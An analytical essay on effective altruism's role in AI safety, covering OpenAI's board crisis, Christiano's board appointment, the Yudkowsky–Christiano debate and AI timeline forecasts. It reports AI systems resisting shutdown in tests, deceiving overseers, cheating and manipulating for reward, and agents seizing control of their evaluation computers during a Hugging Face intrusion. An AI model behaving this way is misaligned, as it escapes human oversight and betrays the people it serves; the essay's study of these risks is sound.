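Commenters replied that pledged money may not have been paid, so the grant may have mattered more than 3% suggests. Hoffman answered that this made things worse, because Open Philanthropy would then have been helping a dangerous organisation to grow. OpenAI's spending supports the commenters' point about the grant's size. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies that $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that year's costs. Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI would otherwise have called on its other donors or turned to investors sooner. That is plausible given who its backers were, but it means the grant did little to speed up OpenAI or keep it out of investors' hands, so its value depended almost entirely on what Karnofsky could do with his board seat.

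### What a board seat was supposed to achieve

For a board seat like this to make AI safer, five things have to go right. The director has to learn what the company is really doing, and then has to change its decisions. Employees who share the director's concerns have to stay, since a person who visits once a week can't supervise a laboratory alone. When the director leaves, someone with similar priorities has to take over. And if the chief executive resists, the board's legal power to replace him has to work in practice. If each had an independent 70% chance, all five would happen about 17% of the time. Open Philanthropy could have accepted those odds, since it said it would invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

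Karnofsky got access, and OpenAI listed him among the remaining directors when Musk left the board in early 2018. His influence is much harder to establish. People who know him say that he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that confidentiality prevents them from giving examples. In 2019, while he was a director, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. He may have made those arrangements safer, but no public record shows that he did.

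Karnofsky's allies Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with other former colleagues. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which Fortune (2025) cites, the Amodeis described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Christiano, another ally, left in 2021. Karnofsky gave up his board seat the same year, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded a competitor.

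Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. Some people have inferred that Karnofsky chose her as his replacement. He may have, but the only evidence is her career and the timing. Whether or not he chose her, she had concerns similar to his and was on the board during the 2023 crisis.

### Five days in November

By late 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. On 17 November four of them voted to dismiss Altman: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. In an announcement quoted by Fortune (2023), they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours.

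Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI department. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Altman was chief executive again four days after his dismissal, according to Good Morning America. Toner and McCauley left the board.

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and the employees could work elsewhere. If the employees had all left, the board would have controlled a charity with almost no staff. California Insider quotes Altman as later saying that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own kind.

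A plan that depended on a handful of part-time directors outmanoeuvring a popular chief executive and his largest investor was always likely to fail. Defenders of the 2017 grant can fairly say that the result was in doubt for several days, and that they would now be citing the board seat as a success if Altman had stayed away. The directors also hurt their chances with mistakes that had little to do with the structure. They did not foresee the revolt, and they never gave employees a reason that might have persuaded some of them to stay.

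### Why the directors did it

The fullest account came in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland, California. Toner testified by video that there was no single cause. According to Newsday (2026), she described "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, and said that the process began when Sutskever confided his worries to her. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that senior staff had complained to them about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty.

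Sutskever confirmed that he had considered, for at least a year, trying to remove Altman. He had spent about that long collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, complained that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied the charge, blamed "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

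None of these witnesses said that the board dismissed Altman because OpenAI had built something too dangerous. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated the dismissal earlier, after Altman's return, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI said the firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. O'Brien and Hadero reported that the firm also found that the directors had acted in good faith and within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

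Toner's account is compatible with those findings, because WilmerHale did not rule out that Altman had misled the board. However, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The trial witnesses spoke under oath, which makes their accounts more valuable, though Sutskever and Murati had since founded AI companies and Musk owned a competitor.

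The dismissal also had something to do with safety. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the directors' warning signs. It adds that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. If these accounts are accurate, Altman was sometimes untruthful about safety procedures and about a critic of them. A board that can't rely on what it hears about safety reviews can't do the job Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2017, even if every model turns out to be harmless.

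### Why effective altruism got the blame

In November 2023, many reporters and investors had a simpler explanation, that effective altruists had tried to stop AI progress by removing Sam Altman. This was easy to believe because Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The collapse of FTX a year earlier had also made the movement notorious. Since the directors refused to explain themselves, journalists had to infer a motive from the directors' careers.

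Toner and McCauley cast only two of the four votes. The other two came from D'Angelo and Sutskever, who had compiled the evidence, and neither man was a figure in the movement. The witnesses complained about lying and about executives being set against one another, which could happen at any company. Toner's background may well have made her take weak oversight of an AI company more seriously than another director would have. That is a guess about her state of mind, and even if it is right, such an influence is far from a plot by effective altruists.

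### The safety staff leave

Altman's victory changed who could challenge him within OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told the Oakland jury that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike left. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on maintaining human control over AI systems far more capable than people. Leike accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety and joined Anthropic. OpenAI broke up the team, and within weeks it announced a new Safety and Security Committee that Altman would lead, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024).

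At the end of that year OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team as well. It offered the members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. (The Mendocino Voice reports that the Superalignment team was dissolved at the same time, which conflicts with Morris's report from May.) Under cross-examination Campbell agreed that commercial AI products needed enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft provided, but not that OpenAI's mission necessarily needed it.

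People who resign can draw attention to a problem, but they can no longer fix it from inside. OpenAI also discouraged them from speaking by asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after the press exposed them in May 2024. Until then, a former employee's silence was little indication of whether that person thought OpenAI was safe.

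### Whether to send people there

The 2017 grant had also signalled to effective altruists that OpenAI was a good place to work. Some critics consider this the grant's most harmful effect, since several years of work by talented researchers could easily be worth more to a laboratory than $30 million. 80,000 Hours sent the same signal by advertising OpenAI vacancies on its job board.

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He thought OpenAI's treatment of its staff showed that it was manipulative, and that its leaders could not be trusted to put safety first. He argued that newcomers might read a listing as a recommendation, join with good intentions and end up making a reckless company stronger or more respectable.

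Conor Barnes, who managed the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed with much of the criticism and said he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But he said the organization endorsed the jobs it listed, not the employers. It had already stopped advertising OpenAI roles only loosely connected to safety, and now listed only those in information security and direct safety work. He expected people in such roles to do important work even at a company whose mission he disagreed with.

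Barnes's position makes sense if the work reduces risk. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is useful whoever trained it, and a boycott by the most worried applicants would leave the job to less worried ones. Still, the departures that spring had shown that safety researchers have little control over whether their jobs last, since OpenAI could recruit someone to study the control of superhuman AI and close the team a year later.

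### OpenAI's board in 2026

Musk's lawsuit might have forced changes in how OpenAI is governed. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, testified that a non-profit's directors should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and misrepresents it, even if the product proves safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the non-profit now held a stake worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford.

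On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The dispute then went to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law.

Safety advocates have returned to the board. Since OpenAI restructured in 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has overseen a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a model's release. In September 2026 Christiano joined the committee and the Foundation's board, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). When he previously worked at OpenAI, he helped pioneer reinforcement learning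 from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on AI standards.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board two months after the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stresses that these are rough personal estimates. He thinks researchers could fully automate AI research within anything from several months to several years, and that six months of recursive self-improvement might then bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also warns that training AI agents to maximise reward could teach them to seek power and hide what they are doing.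 If a company builds superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die.

He does not believe OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make this risk acceptable, which he thinks would take coordination within and between countries. He joined because he believes OpenAI could still reduce the risk considerably on its own by strengthening its safeguards, sharing evidence about the danger and slowing down where necessary.

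Christiano's position is better than Karnofsky's was in some respects. He knows the technical work first-hand, and he sits on a committee with a defined power to stop a release. But the old board's authority failed in a confrontation with OpenAI's managers, investors and staff, and nobody outside the company knows whether the committee's power would survive a serious one. Christiano says that his appointment neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices. He asks people to judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but Karnofsky's four years on the board gave outsiders almost nothing to verify.

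## How hard alignment is: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its critics

Christiano's warning on joining OpenAI's board drew attention partly because of his reputation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) said he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Within the AI safety community he was the best-known alternative to Yudkowsky. A commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, who has followed the field since about 2010, remembers the two as its main thinkers for much of that time. Yudkowsky thought alignment needed new foundations, while Christiano thought people had a reasonable chance of aligning the kinds of systems that companies were already building.

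Christiano and Yudkowsky both believed that AI could permanently take control away from humanity, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to prevent this. Their disagreement affects what people worried about AI should do. If Christiano is right, a safety team at an AI company could be doing some of the most useful work in the world. On Yudkowsky's view, the team will almost certainly fail, and in the meantime it may help the company look responsible.

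### New theory or better practice

MIRI wanted to work out the mathematics of a safe agent before anyone built a powerful one. One problem it studied was corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. This is true even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Its designers could reward it for being switched off, but then it might try to get switched off. MIRI looked for a formula that would make an agent accept shutdown without seeking it. Yudkowsky (2022) reported in *AGI Ruin* that the institute had failed to find one.

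Christiano wanted to use machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself to do well on examples or rewards. In an early exchange on the website Arbital, he told Yudkowsky that he thought researchers could turn almost every alignment problem into an ordinary learning problem. They could then try a method on the systems they had, see where it failed and improve it for the next ones. Yudkowsky's main worry was whether anyone could test his disagreement with Christiano before the point where a mistake would be fatal.

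Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, shows the appeal and the weakness of his approach. People compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. This made chatbots far more useful. But if the raters tend to believe confident answers, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. Christiano also thought there was probably no fixed reward that people could safely let an arbitrarily intelligent system maximise, and he put more hope in rewards that become more sophisticated as the system does.

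Open Philanthropy helped pay for MIRI's work despite Karnofsky's low opinion of the institute in 2012. After the $3.75 million grant of 2017, it recommended two-year grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

### How fast AI would take off

Christiano's approach requires a takeoff slow enough for researchers to study several generations of AI between the first useful systems and the first uncontrollable ones. The words "slow" and "fast" have caused some confusion. According to AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI has funded, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano proposed a definition that people could check against economic statistics, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

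If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034, then doubled again during 2035, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, even though the first doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. If output instead rose by only a fifth between 2030 and 2034 and then doubled in 2035, he would call the takeoff fast.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. He reasoned that before an AI can double the economy in a year, a slightly worse one will make it grow by perhaps 50%, probably years earlier. On this view, a slow takeoff means that AI has a large effect sooner.

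In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano held a written debate about Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. Christiano had said that a slow takeoff means AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this wording disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those effects to come later, counting from 2021. Christiano meant that the effects would come well before superintelligence, which could be true even if both arrived late.

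The more important disagreement was over whether intelligence improves smoothly. Yudkowsky relied heavily on the example of human evolution. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter version of his case, notes that human brains can do astrophysics although natural selection never favoured that ability. It concludes that an AI with the same general ability in science would probably far exceed people immediately or very quickly. Christiano thought this was a poor use of the analogy. He expected AI systems to do research much as people do and to get better at improving themselves gradually, rather than suddenly gaining the ability at some crucial point. He also expected that by the time they doubled the pace of AI research, they would be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

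That last claim is central to his optimism, but faster research overall does not guarantee that safety keeps up. A company can usually tell whether a new model is better at programming, but it is much harder to tell whether the model is trustworthy, so AI researchers might improve programming ability much faster than trustworthiness.

Christiano's definition is also a flawed measure of danger, because businesses take time to adopt new technology. A dangerous system could arrive before they have used its predecessors widely enough to double world output. Someone can therefore expect AI to improve quite smoothly and still expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

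### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky published the full list of his reasons for despair on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. He argued that nobody was on course to solve alignment in time, though he didn't think the problem was impossible. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He said he would accept a powerful but imperfectly aligned system if it did something useful enough to protect the world, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

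Later that month, Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He began with 19 points of agreement, some of them very bleak. He thought AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that there might be no agreed warning beforehand. Once AI had a large effect, he thought the world would more likely become unrecognisable within years than decades, and it might take only months. Companies could probably sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so the market would not force them to solve it. In 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made him less hopeful.

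Yudkowsky's list starts from the premise that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone. Scientists normally learn from failure, but nobody would survive a failure here. Christiano agreed, but objected that Yudkowsky often slid from this to a different claim, that experiments beforehand can't teach people anything about alignment. The first crewed Moon landing also had to work the first time, but the engineers had tested nearly everything in advance. Yudkowsky did allow that people could gather information from weaker systems. He and Christiano disagree about how much of it will still be true of stronger ones.

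Yudkowsky thought very little of the alignment achieved in safe training would carry over to dangerous conditions. Developers have to rely on it carrying over because they can't train a system by letting it try to kill people and penalizing it afterwards. Natural selection acted like training to have as many descendants as possible, but people invented contraception once they were intelligent enough. He expected a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals would. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may still behave perfectly throughout training, in which case nothing corrects the goal.

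Christiano accepted much of this too. He wrote that very capable systems with all sorts of motives would do well in training, because doing so would help them keep their influence. But he saw no reason for a sudden leap from safe to dangerous conditions, since developers can keep training a system as it becomes more intelligent. He also preferred to compare training with animal breeding, because developers choose what they select for and natural selection does not. He thought that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have stayed that way across the present range of human behaviour, but that the process might plausibly break down far beyond human abilities, the range that most worried Yudkowsky. Breeding is a better comparison, but it supports hope for early systems much more than for later ones.

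Deception is harder to deal with because it could spoil the experiments themselves. A system that knows its developers are watching might behave well to fool them. Yudkowsky guessed that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after deception did. He also warned against training a system to avoid thoughts that a detector flags as harmful, because such training partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect.

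Christiano answered that researchers could study deception in advance by deliberately producing it in weaker systems. If they failed to solve it, everyone would die, but if they succeeded, they could then study the remaining problems. He doubted that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because training rewards impressive results and weeds out systems that hold back. So before any system could build the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's stories, people would have seen other systems do things nearly as impressive. This is a good reason to expect warnings about an AI's abilities but a weaker reason to expect warnings about its goals, since a system can produce brilliant work in pursuit of almost any goal.

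Yudkowsky also argued that people could not safely use a superhuman system's plans, because they could not work out all the consequences. Christiano replied that in almost every field it is much easier to check an answer than to find it. A proof that took years to discover may take a mathematician only a day to check. But in a footnote he listed some limits of such checking that his own institute, the Alignment Research Center, had described. Some harmful actions have no recognisable consequences for many years, and by then the world may be too complicated for people to judge.

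Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most sharply about what a company should do if it succeeded in aligning a powerful AI. Yudkowsky expected rivals to be able to destroy the world within a few years of the leading company, so he thought the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped them. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He said he did not advocate this and meant it only to show roughly how much power was needed. Christiano called the idea misguided. He argued that any company able to do this could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought aligned systems could reduce the danger without any single decisive act, by speeding up safety research and convincingly demonstrating what unaligned systems might do.

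Christiano's position is better advice for companies, since a plan to overpower every rival would give governments an excellent reason to attack first. But his alternative still requires the rivals to respond to the demonstrations, and he conceded in the same reply that countries often fail to cooperate even when the stakes are obvious.

Much of Christiano's complaint was about Yudkowsky's confidence. He thought people mostly did not know how hard alignment was, and that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility proved little because society had put so little effort into the problem. He said Yudkowsky had been wrong to predict that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and to expect real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. These errors are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but they do not refute the argument about having only one try.

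### From research to advocacy

If MIRI was right about the difficulty of alignment, its own research was very unlikely to be ready in time. The institute shifted its priorities to policy and public communication during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. It had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people until researchers understood such systems much better and could secure them against misuse. MIRI continued some technical research, but this was no longer its main plan.

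MIRI was now campaigning for something close to the one way of preventing AGI that Yudkowsky had allowed for, which was to stop progress in both hardware and software completely, across the whole world. The new strategy may look like a reversal because *AGI Ruin* had listed among its lethal problems that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so if the leading companies hold back, weaker ones will build it later.

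MIRI's decision makes sense if the alternatives have almost no chance of working. A treaty with a 5% chance of success is an excellent plan if technical work has a 0.1% chance, but a poor one if technical work will probably succeed. So people in effective altruism who were closer to Christiano's view could support MIRI's warnings about the danger and still think that technical safety deserved most of the money.

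The change also lent some support to Karnofsky, who in 2012 had doubted that theories worked out so far in advance would be useful. MIRI's staff could answer that they had been right to start early and that the problem had proved as hard as they feared. Both sides may be right. An institute's failure alone does not show whether its problem was nearly impossible or its method was wrong.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

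In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. In Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview about the book, Soares defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. He says that if anyone builds it, the most likely outcome is that literally everybody dies. This is slightly more cautious than the title. The argument has roughly five premises:

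1. Companies grow modern AI systems rather than build them, so nobody can find a system's goals in its code and correct them there.
2. A system grown in this way will end up with goals that its makers did not intend.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would do better at them if it took the resources people need to live, or removed the people who might stop it.
4. In a conflict with a superintelligence, humanity would lose.
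5. The first such failure would be final, so nobody could learn from it.

Few researchers would dispute the first premise. Soares says that when ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually trace the fault to something they wrote. To make an AI model, they instead run a process that repeatedly adjusts trillions of numbers until the machine can hold a conversation. They understand the process but not how the finished machine talks. If it threatens a reporter, as the chatbot Sydney did, they can't find and delete a line of code that caused the threat.

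Sydney is also evidence for the second premise, as are laboratory tests in which models tried to avoid being shut down, though Soares admits that those tests were somewhat contrived. These examples show that AI systems do things nobody asked for, but they fall far short of showing that a more advanced system would have goals incompatible with human life. Dog breeders understand dogs' brains no better than programmers understand models, yet they have bred animals that rarely attack their owners.

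The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise. A system might have slightly wrong goals and still care enough about people to leave them alive. Yudkowsky answers that intense optimisation makes small errors large, because a superintelligence would search through options that nobody had thought to rule out. This is plausible for a system that pursues one goal without limit, but less obviously true of a system with many goals, some of which its makers got right.

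In his 2022 reply, Christiano almost completely accepted the fourth premise. He thought humanity had very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. He also accepted that the first critical try has to succeed, but he did not accept the picture of a single superintelligence appearing in a world otherwise like today's. He argued that earlier systems would already have greatly advanced research, including alignment research, or caused more ordinary disasters. The book's conclusion follows only if those systems help too little or too late.

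MacAskill's wider programme for effective altruism, which appeared the month after the book, is worth the effort only if people have a reasonable chance of keeping control of AI. If Soares is right, the people MacAskill recruits will be preparing for a future that won't happen. If Soares is too pessimistic and they all work on preventing superintelligence instead, society may lose its freedom to the few people who own AI, even though AI stays under human control.

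### How the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changed the argument

MIRI's view barely moved, since the book drew much the same conclusion as the list of 2022. Christiano's moved a long way. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at about 10%, or somewhat more if AI came soon, and agreed that this was lower than many worried people would say. He suggested that a serious effort might halve it, and that one additional person could easily contribute a thousandth of the improvement:

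5% × 1/1,000 = 0.005%, or one chance in 20,000

He thought one person's work was well worth that, because he expected a large research field to have years to make progress.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the Hinton Lectures that Christiano gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, with an introduction by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Geoffrey Hinton co-founded the series. Christiano told the audience that his most important sentence was that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.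 He hoped for better, but considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He thought the risk of losing control within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In September he had estimated 4% for the same length of time. The two statements are compatible, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. The coin flip estimate differs from both because it assumes that nobody slows down. Christiano says that no model or set of past cases can supply a reliable number.

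He changed his mind mainly because AI had advanced much faster than he expected, which he told Patel was the most obvious way he had been wrong. He cited two recent developments. The first was how well AI systems now did research in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. The second was evidence from Anthropic and from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, which he thought was consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months.

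If his forecast is right, it also undermines his old expectation of a slow takeoff. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so a superintelligence that arrived in 2027 and doubled the economy within a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own definition. The economy might not double that quickly, because factories and power stations take time to build, but the delay would do little to help governments control the superintelligence.

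The evidence about how AI systems behave is more mixed. Christiano says in the lectures that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Yudkowsky predicted this in 2022, when he warned about training against a detector. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents ended up controlling the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

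However, all this became visible while people could still respond, as Christiano had said it would. Researchers can study real cases of deception, and AI systems made striking contributions to science before any of them could overpower a government. Mowshowitz also points out that a system which captures its own reward might have no reason to control anything else, or might avoid trying because of the risk, and that people might notice in time. But if Christiano's present forecast is anywhere near correct, Yudkowsky was right to doubt that people would have long to act on the warnings.

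MIRI and Christiano still disagree about what to do. MIRI wants AI development to halt until the science has caught up. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they build the security and oversight that would let them stop later. He fears that if a company with poor security pauses while it has a dangerous model, someone will steal the model and continue development less carefully.

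Christiano's research has moved closer to MIRI's original goal. He told reporters in October that reinforcement learning from human feedback "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. His Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely, and he puts the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

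## When powerful AI will arrive and what that implies

Open Philanthropy was trying to forecast the speed of AI progress long before that speed alarmed Christiano. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate rested on judgement, and the foundation later asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to estimate the date of transformative AI more systematically. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that her answer mattered because the foundation had about $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. A funder that expects powerful AI in fifty years can first train a generation of researchers, but one that expects it in five should pay people who can already do the work.

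Cotra wrote in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) that the project grew out of discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei, but that the conclusions were her own. When she posted the draft on LessWrong that September, she asked readers in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) not to share its graphs widely, because it might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view. Effective altruists were soon arguing about the draft.

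### Biological anchors

Cotra estimates how much computation a human brain does and how much it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. She then projects how much computation a developer will be able to afford each year to estimate when it will be enough to train such an AI.

The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It drew on work by Joe Carlsmith, who thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible.

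That is the computation needed to run a brain, and training an AI takes far more. Cotra used six comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much more. The lowest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is the computation done by the nervous systems of every animal in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A third anchor uses the amount of information in the human genome. The other three assume developers train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, from seconds to years.

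These anchors are up to 17 powers of ten apart. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among them and kept 10% for the possibility that all were much too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. David Roodman, who reviewed an early draft, mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. If only one anchor can be right, a weighted mixture of all six mostly reflects the forecaster's uncertainty.

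For the third step, Cotra projected three trends. Computation gets cheaper, better algorithms need less of it, and companies spend more on it. A simplified example shows how they combine. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives about 10²³ FLOP for the training of GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020. Suppose transformative AI would take 10³⁴ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, a figure near the middle of Cotra's range. The gap is a factor of 100 billion, or about 36.5 doublings. Now suppose that a dollar buys twice as much computation every two and a half years, that algorithms become twice as efficient in the same time, and that spending doubles every two years:

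0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year

36.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 28 years, which means 2048

If algorithms instead become twice as efficient every year, the total rises to 1.9 doublings a year and the crossing comes in 2039. If spending also doubles every year, it comes in 2035. If the 10³⁴ figure is a hundred times too high and the trends stay as they were, the date moves only from 2048 to 2043. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to the growth rates than to the estimate of the brain, which people argued about most.

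Cotra's own model was more complicated. She expected spending to jump early and then slow down, because no company can spend more than the economy produces. She also turned the single date into a range. In the example, a developer in 2036 could afford the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP. If there is a 15% chance that this much is enough, there is a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which was roughly Cotra's actual estimate. Her median, the year by which she put the chance at 50%, was about 2050.

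### Yudkowsky's objection and Cotra's revision

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021, in the essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that you can infer almost nothing about what one needs from what the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected AGI to come from some discovery that made the old calculation irrelevant, probably before 2050. He also mentioned a joke among forecasters that human-level AI is always 30 years away, which was also Cotra's estimate.

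Karnofsky replied later that month. He wanted the report to set rough limits on the date, not pinpoint the year. He argued that if developers could probably afford to reach transformative AI this century by brute force, with methods much like existing ones, a better method could only make it arrive sooner. That was enough for Open Philanthropy, because the case for funding AI safety in 2021 did not depend on whether the median was 2040 or 2060.

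This is a good defence of Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a priority, but a weaker defence of using the report to plan. One forecaster recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he believed and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked him why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050. The spreadsheet does at least show where two people disagree. If one thinks algorithms improve twice as fast as the other does, they can measure the rate of improvement.

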